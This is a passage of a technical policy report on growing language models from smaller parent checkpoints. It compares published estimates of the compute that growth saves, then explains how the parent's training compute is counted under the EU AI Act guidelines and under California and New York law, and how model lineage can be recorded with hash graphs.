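Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. At a given compute, the grown model's loss is 1.3% lower. To find the saving, set the two losses equal and solve for the ratio of the compute budgets:

C_grown / C_scratch = (2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.9868^16.75 ≈ 0.80

The total saving is therefore 20%. Because the curve is so flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, and the result is sensitive to errors in the fit. If the 2.394 were off by 0.005, the saving would be 17% or 23%. The fit also gives both series the same exponent, which makes the percentage saving equal at every scale, so it can't show whether growth becomes more or less useful as models get larger.

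The other claim is that InfiX-V1's base model delivers about eight times as much "intelligence per compute" as the next-best model in a comparison with other developers' models. InfiX AI defined this metric to rate how efficiently a whole training recipe turns compute into capability. InfiX-V1's recipe also changes the data at each growth stage, with more rare knowledge when the model gets wider, harder mathematics and code when it gets deeper, and higher-quality text toward the end. The compared models also differ in architecture and data. The 20% saving from growth in the controlled experiment corresponds to a factor of 1.25, which could explain only a small part of the factor of eight. The recipe also balances the experts better across chips, which raises training efficiency by 8%, but this saves time on the hardware without changing the number of operations.

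InfiX AI also took a checkpoint of a model with 16 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, either enlarged it or continued training it as before, and compared average scores on 11 tests at equal compute. Adding depth raised the average by 4.8 points, and adding width raised it by 0.7. In another run, adding width raised the average by 0.9 points, and adding depth afterward raised it by another 3.5. These results can help a developer decide what to do with a model that has stopped improving. They don't show that growth beats training the larger model from scratch, because the baseline is the smaller model.

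### Cheap and expensive parents

The choice between the two measures matters much more for some of these results than for others:

| Source | Growth | Total saving | Parent-free saving | Loss compared with scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Language Models* | 4.5B to 9B, depth | Depends on the parent's tokens | Just under 40% | Similar |
| *Stacking Your Transformers* | To 7B, depth | 35% | 36% | Equal |
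| Yu and colleagues | 0.45B to 1.5B active, width | 35% | 50% | 0.019 higher |
| *Scaling depth capacity* | 0.15B to 7B, depth | 78% | 80% | Within 0.2% |
| *InfiX-V1* | One step in depth | 20% | – | Equal |

The two columns are close when the parent used little of the total compute. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, the 7-billion-parameter model's parent accounted for about 1% of the total. In the widest *SPARKLING* run, the parent accounted for 23%, so the saving is correspondingly larger when its compute is excluded. When the parent is a finished model, the prior compute can exceed the additional compute, and growth may show a saving only if the prior compute is excluded.

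### Heavily trained parents

Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about growing finished models. In *Recycling Pretrained Checkpoints*, Wang, Ding and colleagues report that training the parent for longer produces a better grown model. Their largest experiment started with a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on about 600 billion tokens. They grew it to 35 billion parameters by increasing its depth from 28 to 54 layers, then trained it on 300 billion tokens. Next they doubled the number of experts, which brought it to 70 billion parameters, and trained it on another 100 billion tokens. The final model averaged 64.17 on a set of standard tests, while a model trained from scratch with the same additional compute averaged 57.99. The paper's headline gain of 10.66% is this 6.18-point difference divided by the lower score.

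That baseline leaves out the compute used to train the parent. By a rough count from the layers, experts and tokens, the model trained from scratch used about 60% as much compute as the grown model did over all three stages. The difference is smaller when the grown model is compared with the 17-billion-parameter model trained further to the same total compute, which scored 61.71, about 2.5 points lower.

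Wang, Ding and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison on a smaller model, which grew in depth from 3 billion to 6 billion parameters. They took parents from different points in one training run. In one experiment every grown model got the same additional compute, and in another the total was fixed, so a longer-trained parent left less compute for training after growth. The final test scores were:

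| Parent's training steps | Equal additional compute | Equal total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (from scratch) | 38.79 | 45.03 |
| 8,000 | 42.07 | 47.66 |
| 24,000 | 46.00 | 47.80 |
| 32,000 | 46.75 | 48.15 |
| 64,000 | 47.81 | 46.12 |
| 88,000 | 48.99 | – |

When the parent's training compute wasn't counted, training the parent for longer nearly always helped, but with diminishing returns. Scores rose by 3.9 points between 8,000 and 24,000 parent steps, but by only 1.2 between 64,000 and 88,000. At equal total compute, the best parents were those that stopped training early or midway. When the researchers averaged the last few measurements to reduce noise, models grown from parents with 56,000 or more steps scored slightly lower than the one trained from scratch. The researchers recommend using at least roughly as much compute after growth as before it.

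They also advise growing from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate starts to fall. In their experiments, training the parent further helped less once this final decay began, probably because all the grown models restarted at the same constant rate. Public releases are usually the finished version, so a developer who downloads a parent may not have an earlier checkpoint to use.

Liew and Kato (2025) take the opposing view in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*. They trained parents of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for different lengths of time, doubled or quadrupled the size of some by stacking or widening, and measured how quickly the loss fell afterward. The results fit the type of formula that they and Takase had found for upcycling, in which a longer-trained parent gives a better start but slower improvement after growth. Heavily trained parents also produced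 larger gradients after growth, which Liew and Kato take as a sign that the weights are in a steep region of the loss landscape, where further optimization is difficult.

Their measurements don't contradict those of Wang, Ding and colleagues. For a model stacked from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, the losses were:

| Tokens after growth | Parent trained on 9.2B tokens | Parent trained on 36.9B | Parent trained on 73.8B |
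|---|---|---|---|
| 147.6B | 2.1997 | 2.1955 | 2.1913 |
| 184.5B | 2.1823 | 2.1792 | 2.1764 |
| 221.5B | 2.1780 | 2.1753 | 2.1728 |
| 258.4B | 2.1659 | 2.1637 | 2.1616 |

In every row, the longest-trained parent gave the lowest loss, which agrees with the claim that prior compute helps when it isn't counted. But its advantage over the shortest-trained parent shrank from 0.0083 to 0.0043 as training continued, which is the saturation Liew and Kato describe. Their formula predicts that the order will eventually reverse. They looked for this reversal in a much smaller model, with up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the differences were too small to separate from random variation.

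The same table allows a comparison at roughly equal total compute. Training the parent on 73.8 billion tokens instead of 9.2 billion takes as much extra compute as training the grown model, which is twice the size, on about 32 billion tokens. This extra parent training lowered the final loss by 0.004 to 0.008. Using slightly more compute to train the grown model on another 36.9 billion tokens lowered the loss by 0.010 to 0.011 on average. The individual steps are noisy, and in one of them the extra parent training was the better use of compute. On the whole, though, a developer who trains both models would do better to grow early, as Wang, Ding and colleagues also found at equal total compute.

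The choice of baseline therefore explains most of the disagreement. Both groups find that a longer-trained parent is better if someone else has already trained it, and both sets of data suggest that training a parent for a long time just to grow it is a poor use of compute. They differ mainly in emphasis, because one group reports the final result and the other reports the rate of improvement.

It is uncertain how long a parent stays useful, even when its own training compute isn't counted. Liew and Kato extrapolate their formulas to estimate when growth stops helping. For a 100-billion-parameter parent doubled in size by stacking, they put this point at 13 trillion tokens. Training for that long both before and after growth would give no better result than training the larger model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, so all of the parent's compute would be wasted. The estimate extrapolates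 a hundredfold from models of about a billion parameters, so it indicates little more than that such a point exists.

Mallik and colleagues tested how much larger a model can become before growth loses its advantage. They grew language models only in width, using their own method, which shrinks and pads the parent's weights. Doubling the size was the most reliable choice. The benefit was largest when the grown model trained on no more than 20 tokens per parameter, and it faded with longer training. With Net2Net, no growth factor beat training from scratch at the largest training budgets, even when the parent's training compute was not counted.

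Their main results leave out the parent's compute, but they also repeated the analysis for a 287-million-parameter model with the parent included, which shows the effect of the accounting on a single set of runs. The table gives the largest growth factor that still beat training from scratch, where 1 means that no growth did:

| Compute budget | Parent free | Parent counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65 × 10¹⁸ | 12.4 | 8.3 |
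| 4.01 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 7.54 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 8.72 × 10¹⁸ | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 9.90 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 | 1.0 |

At the two largest budgets, growth saved no compute once the parent's training was counted. The sudden drop from 4.0 to 1.0 probably exaggerates the change, because the factors come from curves fitted to few runs. When Mallik and colleagues resampled the data for the largest budget, the estimate that excludes the parent's compute varied by about 2 in either direction.

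Counting the parent's training compute also weakens the case for doubling a model's size. If both models train on the same number of tokens per parameter, a parent that is g times smaller takes 1/g² as much compute. A parent half the size of the grown model therefore adds 25% to the training compute, while one a quarter of the size adds about 6%. The small growth factors that work most reliably with an existing parent add the most compute when the developer has to train the parent first.

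The limit of 20 tokens per parameter would rule out most current models, which train for far longer, but it may apply mainly to growth in width. The stacked 410-million-parameter model in *Stacking Your Transformers* was still ahead at 1,800 tokens per parameter, with its parent's compute included, but that parent had stopped after 10 billion tokens. No experiment here combines a heavily trained parent, very long training after growth and a baseline with the same total compute. A developer would need that comparison to judge whether growing a modern finished model would save compute.

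## Counting the compute of a grown model under current rules

Adding up what developers spent on a grown model is easier than working out what growth saved, because it needs no comparison with a model that nobody trained. The 6ND estimate applies to each stage of training separately, using the model's size at that stage, and the total is the sum over the stages:

C = Σ 6 × Nᵢ × Dᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of parameters during stage i (active parameters, for a mixture-of-experts model), and Dᵢ is the number of training tokens in that stage alone. Suppose a developer trains a dense 35-billion-parameter parent on 30 trillion tokens, grows it to 70 billion parameters and trains it on another 10 trillion:

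| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| After growth | 70 billion | 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 40 trillion | 1.05 × 10²⁵ |

It is easy to undercount or overcount the total. Using only the log of the last job gives 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, 40% of the total. Using the final size and the overall token count from a published description gives 6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 40 × 10¹² = 1.68 × 10²⁵, which is 60% too high. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so the undercount puts this model well below the threshold when it is actually just above it.

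The second mistake is harmless for a model far below any threshold, because it gives an upper bound. For example, the estimate for InfiX-V1 from its final active parameter count is too high but still far below 10²⁵.

A new stage begins whenever the number of operations per token changes, even if the parameter count stays the same. This happens, for example, when a developer starts using more experts per token or looping some of the layers. The growth step itself adds almost no compute, even with a learned operator such as LiGO.

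Each stage ends at the checkpoint that the developer grew, which may not be the parent's last one. Wang, Ding and colleagues advise growing from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls. If the developer in the example had grown the checkpoint saved at 24 trillion tokens, the prior compute would be 5.0 × 10²⁴, even though the parent's documentation would correctly list 30 trillion tokens.

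### Frozen layers, discarded layers and shared parents

If a developer freezes the inherited weights after growth, the sum needs a correction, because a frozen weight takes four operations per token if there are trained layers below it and two if there are none, instead of six. Suppose the developer in the example freezes the 35 billion inherited parameters and spreads the new layers among them. The second stage then takes about

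10 × 10¹² × (6 × 35 × 10⁹ + 4 × 35 × 10⁹) = 3.5 × 10²⁴

operations, compared with 4.2 × 10²⁴ if every weight trains. Counting only the trained parameters would give 2.1 × 10²⁴.

If a developer drops a quarter of the parent's layers during growth, one could count only three quarters of the parent's compute, or about 4.7 × 10²⁴ instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴. The full figure is easier to defend because the discarded layers helped produce the inputs or gradients used to train the surviving layers, which would otherwise have different weights. This argument gets weaker as the share of reused weights shrinks. If a developer keeps only the parent's vocabulary matrices, the new model still benefits from the parent's training, but counting all of that training compute seems excessive.

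Copying a model's layers doesn't multiply the compute used to train them. SOLAR contains 16 of its parent's layers twice, but Mistral trained them only once. Compute for a shared ancestor is also counted only once. If a developer trains three copies of one parent on different data and merges them into a mixture-of-experts model, the total is the parent's compute plus the compute used to further train each copy.

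When one parent has several grown descendants, each descendant's total includes the parent's full compute. If the developer in the example grows the 35-billion-parameter model into two different 70-billion-parameter models, each has a total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding those totals gives 2.1 × 10²⁵, which counts the parent twice. The chips performed only (6.3 + 4.2 + 4.2) × 10²⁴ = 1.47 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator needs the total for each model to know how much compute went into it, and the count without duplication to know how much computing the company did. Both figures can be calculated from a ledger that records compute by stage, but not from one that records only a total for each model.

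### How the EU guidelines treat reused weights

The European Commission published its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models on 18 July 2025. They don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

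Under paragraph 121, if a developer creates a model by integrating existing weights, "for example through weight initialization", the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's cumulative training compute. This includes grown models. The total for the example is therefore 1.05 × 10²⁵, and the model is legally presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

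Some internal references in the document's English text of 18 July 2025 are wrong. References to the definition of training compute lead to paragraph 115, but the definition is in paragraph 118. References to the one-third rule for modified models lead to paragraph 60 instead of 63.

Paragraph 119 gives the general principle behind the count, which is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Paragraph 122 lists what providers may leave out:

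- model evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory experiments that only taught the staff something
- training of auxiliary models, such as reward models
- recomputation of intermediate results to save memory
- training of the "parent models" used in distillation

The exclusion of exploratory experiments covers trial runs of growth operators, as long as the final model doesn't inherit weights from those runs. Recomputation is also excluded, so a provider who counts compute from chip usage may subtract the repeated forward passes.

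The last item is easy to misread because the Commission uses "parent model" for the teacher in distillation, the existing model whose outputs a new model learns from. Engineers also use the term for the smaller model in growth. A developer could therefore conclude that the compute used to train a growth parent doesn't count either, but paragraph 121 requires developers to count it. If the 35-billion-parameter model in the example had served only as a teacher, its 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations of training would not count toward the new model's total. The compute used to produce its outputs would probably still count, at least where those outputs were non-public synthetic data.

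The distinction between reusing a model's weights and learning from its outputs is hard to justify by the Commission's own principle, because a teacher's training also contributes to the new model's capabilities. The distinction is practical, though, because a transfer of weights is a definite event that someone can record, while a teacher's influence is a matter of degree and text written by older models is now widespread on the public internet. An entry such as "based on model X" is therefore too vague, and the record has to state whether the new model started from X's weights, learned from X's outputs, or both.

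### The formulas and the error margin

The guidelines offer two ways to estimate compute: the hardware method and, for some dense models only, the 6ND formula. If the number of chips varies during a run, paragraph 128 has a provider using the hardware method calculate each period separately and add the results. The guidelines give no matching instruction for using 6ND when a model's size changes, although the obvious equivalent is to apply the formula to each stage and add the results.

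Under paragraph 123, an estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 1.05 × 10²⁵, the true value may lie between about 7.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.37 × 10²⁵. That range includes the threshold, but the duty to notify depends on the estimate itself, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.05 × 10²⁵ has to notify. The margin is too narrow to cover either of the two mistakes described above, because a report of 4.2 × 10²⁴ would allow for a true value of at most 5.5 × 10²⁴, and a report of 1.68 × 10²⁵ for a true value of at least 1.18 × 10²⁵.

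Uncertainty about the parent's compute can quickly use up the margin. Parent training makes up 60% of the total in the example, so a 50% error in the parent's compute causes a 30% error in the total, even if the developer knows the second stage's compute exactly. Paragraph 123 also requires providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and a rough figure for the parent should appear in that documentation.

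### One provider, one model

If the same provider trains both the parent and the grown model, paragraph 23 treats them as one model. The Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of its "large pre-training run", and counts any later development by or on behalf of the provider as part of the same model. On this reading, the 35-billion-parameter parent and the 70-billion-parameter grown model are one model at two points in its lifecycle, even if the provider sells them under different names. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle.

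This affects when the provider has to notify the Commission. The deadline is two weeks after a model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Providers should estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. A developer who plans only the 35-billion-parameter model expects to use 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and doesn't have to notify the Commission. Once the developer decides to grow the model and train it on another 10 trillion tokens, the expected total passes 10²⁵ and the two-week period begins. The running total won't reach the threshold until about 8.8 trillion tokens into the second stage. An engineer who monitors only the current job would miss this, because that job uses only 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

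In the notification, the provider must give the compute to two significant figures, here 1.1 × 10²⁵, and describe how it calculated the figure, including any approximations. That description is the natural place to list the stages, though the guidelines don't require a breakdown.

Treating all later development as the same model works well for a sequence of updates, but less well when several models are grown from one parent. Two such models both lie downstream of the same pre-training run, so under a literal reading of paragraph 23 they are one model. Adding their compute together would be odd, since training one after the split contributes nothing to the other. Counting compute along each model's line of descent fits the principle in paragraph 119 better, but the text doesn't state this explicitly.

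Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines extend this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". If a grown model is the same model as its parent, it would also seem to have the same transition period. The Commission presumably had updates and fine-tuning in mind, rather than a model that doubles in size.

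### When another company grows the model

If a company grows a model that another company trained, the European Commission considers the second company a provider in its own right only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under paragraph 63, an indication of this is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

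In the example, a third of the parent's compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ and the second stage takes 4.2 × 10²⁴, so the second company becomes a provider. It passes the line after 5 trillion tokens. If the parent has N parameters and D tokens of training, and the grown model is g times as large, the line comes at

D / (3g)

tokens, as long as all the weights train. For a model that doesn't grow, that is a third of the original token count, and for one that doubles it is a sixth. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the compute for a given modification is normally proportional to the size of the model, which assumes that the size stays the same. Growth breaks that assumption in the direction of stricter treatment, which is reasonable, since doubling a model is a larger change than fine-tuning it.

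The European Commission, in its answers to common questions, describes crossing this line as exceptional. That is true of fine-tuning, but a company that follows the research on growth will often cross it. Wang, Ding and colleagues recommend using at least as much compute after growth as before, which is at least three times the line.

Whether a developer counts the operations in frozen layers can determine whether the second stage exceeds a third of the parent's compute. With the inherited half of the model frozen, the second stage takes 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 56% of the parent's compute. A developer who multiplied only the trained parameters by the tokens would get 2.1 × 10²⁴, which is exactly a third and so does not exceed the threshold. For models below the systemic-risk class, the guidelines count compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Operations in the frozen layers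 contribute as directly as any others, because the new layers can't compute their gradients unless the signal passes through the frozen ones.

The one-third test requires knowing the parent's compute, which a company that downloaded the parent may not know. If the company can neither find nor estimate the figure, paragraph 64 provides a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose above 10²³. The parent in the example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so under the fallback the company growing it would become a provider after 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A model the size of SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, would reach the fallback threshold after about 520 billion tokens.

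A missing record therefore leads to earlier obligations, so the second company has a reason to ask for the parent's figures. The first company may have no duty to keep them. The AI Act normally requires providers to document for the authorities the computational resources they used, but it exempts those who release a model under a free and open-source license, unless the model poses systemic risk. Openly licensed models are also the easiest for other companies to grow. An outsider can still estimate the parent's compute from its size and token count if the developer published both.

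At first, the new provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used for it. However, paragraph 121 does not exclude the compute someone else used to train the original weights from the total. The second company's model has a cumulative compute of 1.05 × 10²⁵, so it falls into the systemic-risk class, although the parent did not and the company itself used less than half the threshold. The guidelines discuss companies that modify a model already in that class, but they don't work through a case in which the modification brings the model into it.

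The two tests can also give conflicting results. If the parent was already close to 10²⁵, another company can push the total over the threshold by adding far less than a third of the parent's compute. The total then indicates systemic risk, while the one-third criterion suggests that the company making the addition isn't a provider. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change in systemic risk was significant. A sentence in the guidelines on which test takes priority would resolve the conflict.

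### Models below the systemic-risk class

For smaller models, the text does not settle whether a parent's compute counts at all. Paragraph 118 defines training compute as cumulative compute when a model has systemic risk or is being assessed for it, and as "the total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model" for all other purposes. The rule on reused weights in paragraph 121 mentions only the cumulative figure.

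The narrower definition can be read to include or exclude the parent's training compute. The weight updates in the parent's training contributed directly to the values that the grown model starts with, which supports including that compute. But those updates took place in the parent, which had a different size and perhaps a different owner, so they may not count as updates "in the model". Paragraph 23 favors including the parent's compute if one provider trained both, because the two then count as the same model, but it gives no such support if the providers differ.

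Marco-Mini-Base, which Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba upcycled from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, is above or below the 10²³ level for general-purpose models depending on whether its parent's compute counts. Its training after growth took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, and its parent's training probably took about 1.3 × 10²³, for a total of about 1.6 × 10²³. (The Commission's annex of worked examples includes an unnamed language model with the parent's size and that amount of compute.) If Alibaba counts as a single provider, the total should apply. If a company unconnected with Alibaba had done the same work, it would be unclear which figure to use, and its 2.6 × 10²² operations would be only a fifth of the parent's compute, too little to make the company a provider under the one-third rule.

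The same ambiguity arises if another company modifies Marco-Mini-Base. One-third of the original model's training compute is 5.2 × 10²² operations if the count includes Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and 8.8 × 10²¹ if it doesn't. The narrower reading, which excludes it, would make companies responsible for fewer grown models at the first step but more at the next.

The 10²³ level is also only indicative. A model below it can still be general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks, and a grown model that inherits its parent's abilities probably does. Still, developers who want to know in advance which duties apply would prefer a number, and extending paragraph 121 to both definitions would provide one.

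### The threshold in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but kept the 10²⁵ threshold. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. An unofficial guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none to Article 51, which contains the threshold. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that the obligations for general-purpose models still apply.

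The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without another amendment. France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold in mid-2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ and that the Commission had not committed to an update. A higher threshold would take the model in the example out of the systemic-risk class but would not change how compute is counted.

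### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The list doesn't name growth, but enlarging a model and training it further would almost certainly count as a material modification.

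The example uses far too little compute for this law to apply, so the figures here are ten times larger. A developer who spends 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations on a parent and 4.2 × 10²⁵ after growth reaches a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶. If one company does both, the parent's run is the original training run and growth is the modification, so the total exceeds the threshold. The EU guidelines give the same result.

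When one company trains the parent and another grows it, the count depends on which model the original run belongs to. If the grown model is a modified version of the parent, the count starts with the parent's run, whoever paid for it. If it is a new model whose original run began after growth, the count is 4.2 × 10²⁵. The first reading suits the purpose of the law better, because a modification requires an existing model. California has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule for when the second company takes over responsibility. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, the law applies to those who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, and a company that grows a model does train it.

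Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that have both more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company with less revenue that grows a large open model would have only the lighter duties, even if it counted the model's compute perfectly.

California and the EU also differ in how they treat changes to a regulated model. In California, developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified version of a frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Under the EU's lifecycle rule, a provider that grows its own model updates the existing documentation. A new report for each version would make the growth step easier for outsiders to see, but the required contents, such as release date, languages and intended uses, don't include the parent model or the compute used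 at each stage.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, the National Law Review reported. It didn't mention growth. Distillation is the only form of inheritance for which the EU leaves the source model's compute out of its count.

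An amendment removed both the cost threshold and the distillation clause from the final law, which now follows California's definition of a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because the states share a definition, questions about grown models should have the same answers in both, unless regulators interpret it differently. New York may settle some of these questions first, because the law lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

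| | EU guidelines | California, and New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²³ for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | 10²⁶ |
| Parent trained by the same company | Counts | Counts as the original training run |
| Parent trained by another company | Counts toward 10²⁵, unclear below that class | Probably counts |
| Training after growth | Counts | Counts as a material modification |
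| Training of a distillation teacher | Doesn't count toward cumulative compute | No separate rule, after New York removed its clause |
| When a modifier becomes responsible | Above a third of the original compute, as an indication | When it trains a frontier model |

### Compute spent or compute equivalent

All these rules count the compute that developers spent. If growth saves compute, a grown model can stay below a threshold and still be as capable as a model above it. To correct for this, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose lower thresholds for grown models in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They estimate from published experiments that growth saves 20–76% of training compute. For grown models in the EU, they suggest a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. Their suggested figures for the United States are ten times higher.

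The reasoning is that a grown model should count as if its developer had trained it from scratch. If growth saves a fraction s of the total, then

from-scratch equivalent = compute spent / (1 − s)

At a saving of 50%, a grown model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations is equivalent to an ordinary one trained with 10²⁵. At a saving of 76%, 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations are enough. Counting a grown model by its ordinary equivalent has some logic, because regulators use compute as a stand-in for capability. Growth has also saved compute in some experiments. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, stacking saved about a third, even with the parent's compute included.

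The range is a weak basis for a legal threshold, though. The highest figure comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier, but the same method saved 39% on the language model BERT-Base. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves caution that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure equivalent savings.

Some of the savings figures also leave out the parent's compute, because they assume the developer already has a trained parent. Applying them to a total that includes the parent corrects for the same thing twice. If the parent took 30 units of compute and training after growth took 60, compared with 100 from scratch, the saving is 40% without the parent and 10% with it. Adjusting the total of 90 by the 40% saving gives a from-scratch equivalent of 150, while the 10% saving gives the correct figure of 100. A lower threshold therefore makes more sense under a rule that ignores the parent's compute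 than under the EU's, where counting it removes most of the apparent saving.

The two mistaken sums from the beginning help show how uncertain the from-scratch equivalent is for the 70-billion-parameter model in the example. If the parent's training contributed nothing, the grown model would be no better than a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If each of the parent's tokens was worth as much as a token at full size, the equivalent would be 40 trillion tokens, or 1.68 × 10²⁵ operations, and the saving would be 37.5%. A larger saving would require the grown model to learn faster than one trained at full size throughout. That happened with the lightly trained parents in *Stacking Your Transformers*, but this parent was trained on 857 tokens per parameter, and Liew and Kato's work suggests that such heavily trained parents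 bring diminishing returns. The from-scratch equivalent could well be lower than the 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations the developer used.

Nobody can narrow this down without training the comparison model, which would use the compute that growth was supposed to save. A developer can plan the compute spent in advance, and an inspector can check it against logs. A compute equivalent depends on a scaling curve, the choice of test and an assumption about how long the comparison model would train. Even in the controlled experiment in *InfiX-V1*, the saving was sensitive to small errors in the fit.

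A separate threshold would also need a definition of a grown model. A run that spends its first 1% of tokens at half depth and the rest at full depth saves half a percent of its compute. It would face the same threshold as a run that grew late and saved a great deal, whether that threshold was half or a fifth of the usual one. Developers would have a reason to dispute whether their models count as grown, and regulators would need reliable lineage records to know which threshold to apply. There is also no obvious reason to single out growth, since better data, optimizers and architectures also produce more capability from the same compute, and no rule adjusts for them.

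EU rules already allow for models whose compute is a poor guide to their capability. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it falls short of that level, using evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts from scaling laws. Estimates of the compute needed to train an equivalent model from scratch are better used as evidence in these decisions, where both sides can dispute them for a particular model, than in the compute count. A provider whose parent model contributed little could use such an estimate to argue for an exemption, and the Commission could use one to decide which grown models below the threshold to test first.

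## Recording lineage when the shape changes

The Commission can judge how much a parent contributed only if it knows that the parent exists. The usual way to identify a model file is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns the file's bytes into a short number. The same bytes always give the same hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that matches it. A hash can therefore confirm that a downloaded model is the file its developer released, but it doesn't measure similarity, so it can't identify a modified model's parent. Changing one weight produces an unrelated hash, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a study of lineage tests, notes that hashes stop matching after any modification.

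Fine-tuning keeps the names and shapes of a model's tensors (the arrays that hold the weights), so anyone with both checkpoints can subtract one from the other. Growth prevents this direct comparison because widening changes the dimensions of almost every tensor, and stacking adds layers and renumbers some of the old ones. Right after stacking, hashes of individual tensors can still match the copied layers to the parent's under their new names, but the hashes change with further training.

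### A graph of checkpoints and operations

Connecting the two models reliably requires a record of what happened between them, and a graph is the natural form for it. Each node is a checkpoint, with its hash, its shape and the compute used by the operation that produced it. Each edge is an operation, such as training, growth or merging, and leads from the operation's input checkpoint to its output checkpoint.

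Some engineering teams already keep similar records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how companies run machine learning systems, describes records that link datasets, scripts, settings and trained weights in a Merkle-DAG, a graph in which every entry includes the hashes of the entries it depends on. Altering an entry changes its hash and the hash of every entry that depends on it, so once the final hash is published, any later change to the history behind it can be detected.

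For a growth step laid out like SOLAR's, the edge could contain the following:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Parent | Hash of the weights, 32 layers, number format |
| Operator | Exact version of the growth script and its libraries |
| Layer map | New layers 1–24 from old layers 1–24, new layers 25–48 from old layers 9–32 |
| Random numbers | Generator, seed and size of any noise (none in this case) |
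| Grown model | Hash of the weights before any training, 48 layers |

A checker confirms the parent's hash, runs the operator and compares the hash of the result with the recorded one. This takes very little compute because it involves no training. If the parent has 35 billion parameters and the grown model has 70 billion, the operator reads 70 gigabytes and writes 140 at two bytes per weight. Hashing the output at one gigabyte per second takes less than two and a half minutes.

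The grown model's hash must also be the first entry in the log of the next training stage. If the two hashes differ, the developer may have trained or altered the model in between without recording it.

### What a replay needs in order to match

Nobody appears to have published a test of replaying a growth operator. The closest measured case is quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of quantized models and found that none recorded everything a third party would need to rebuild the quantized file.

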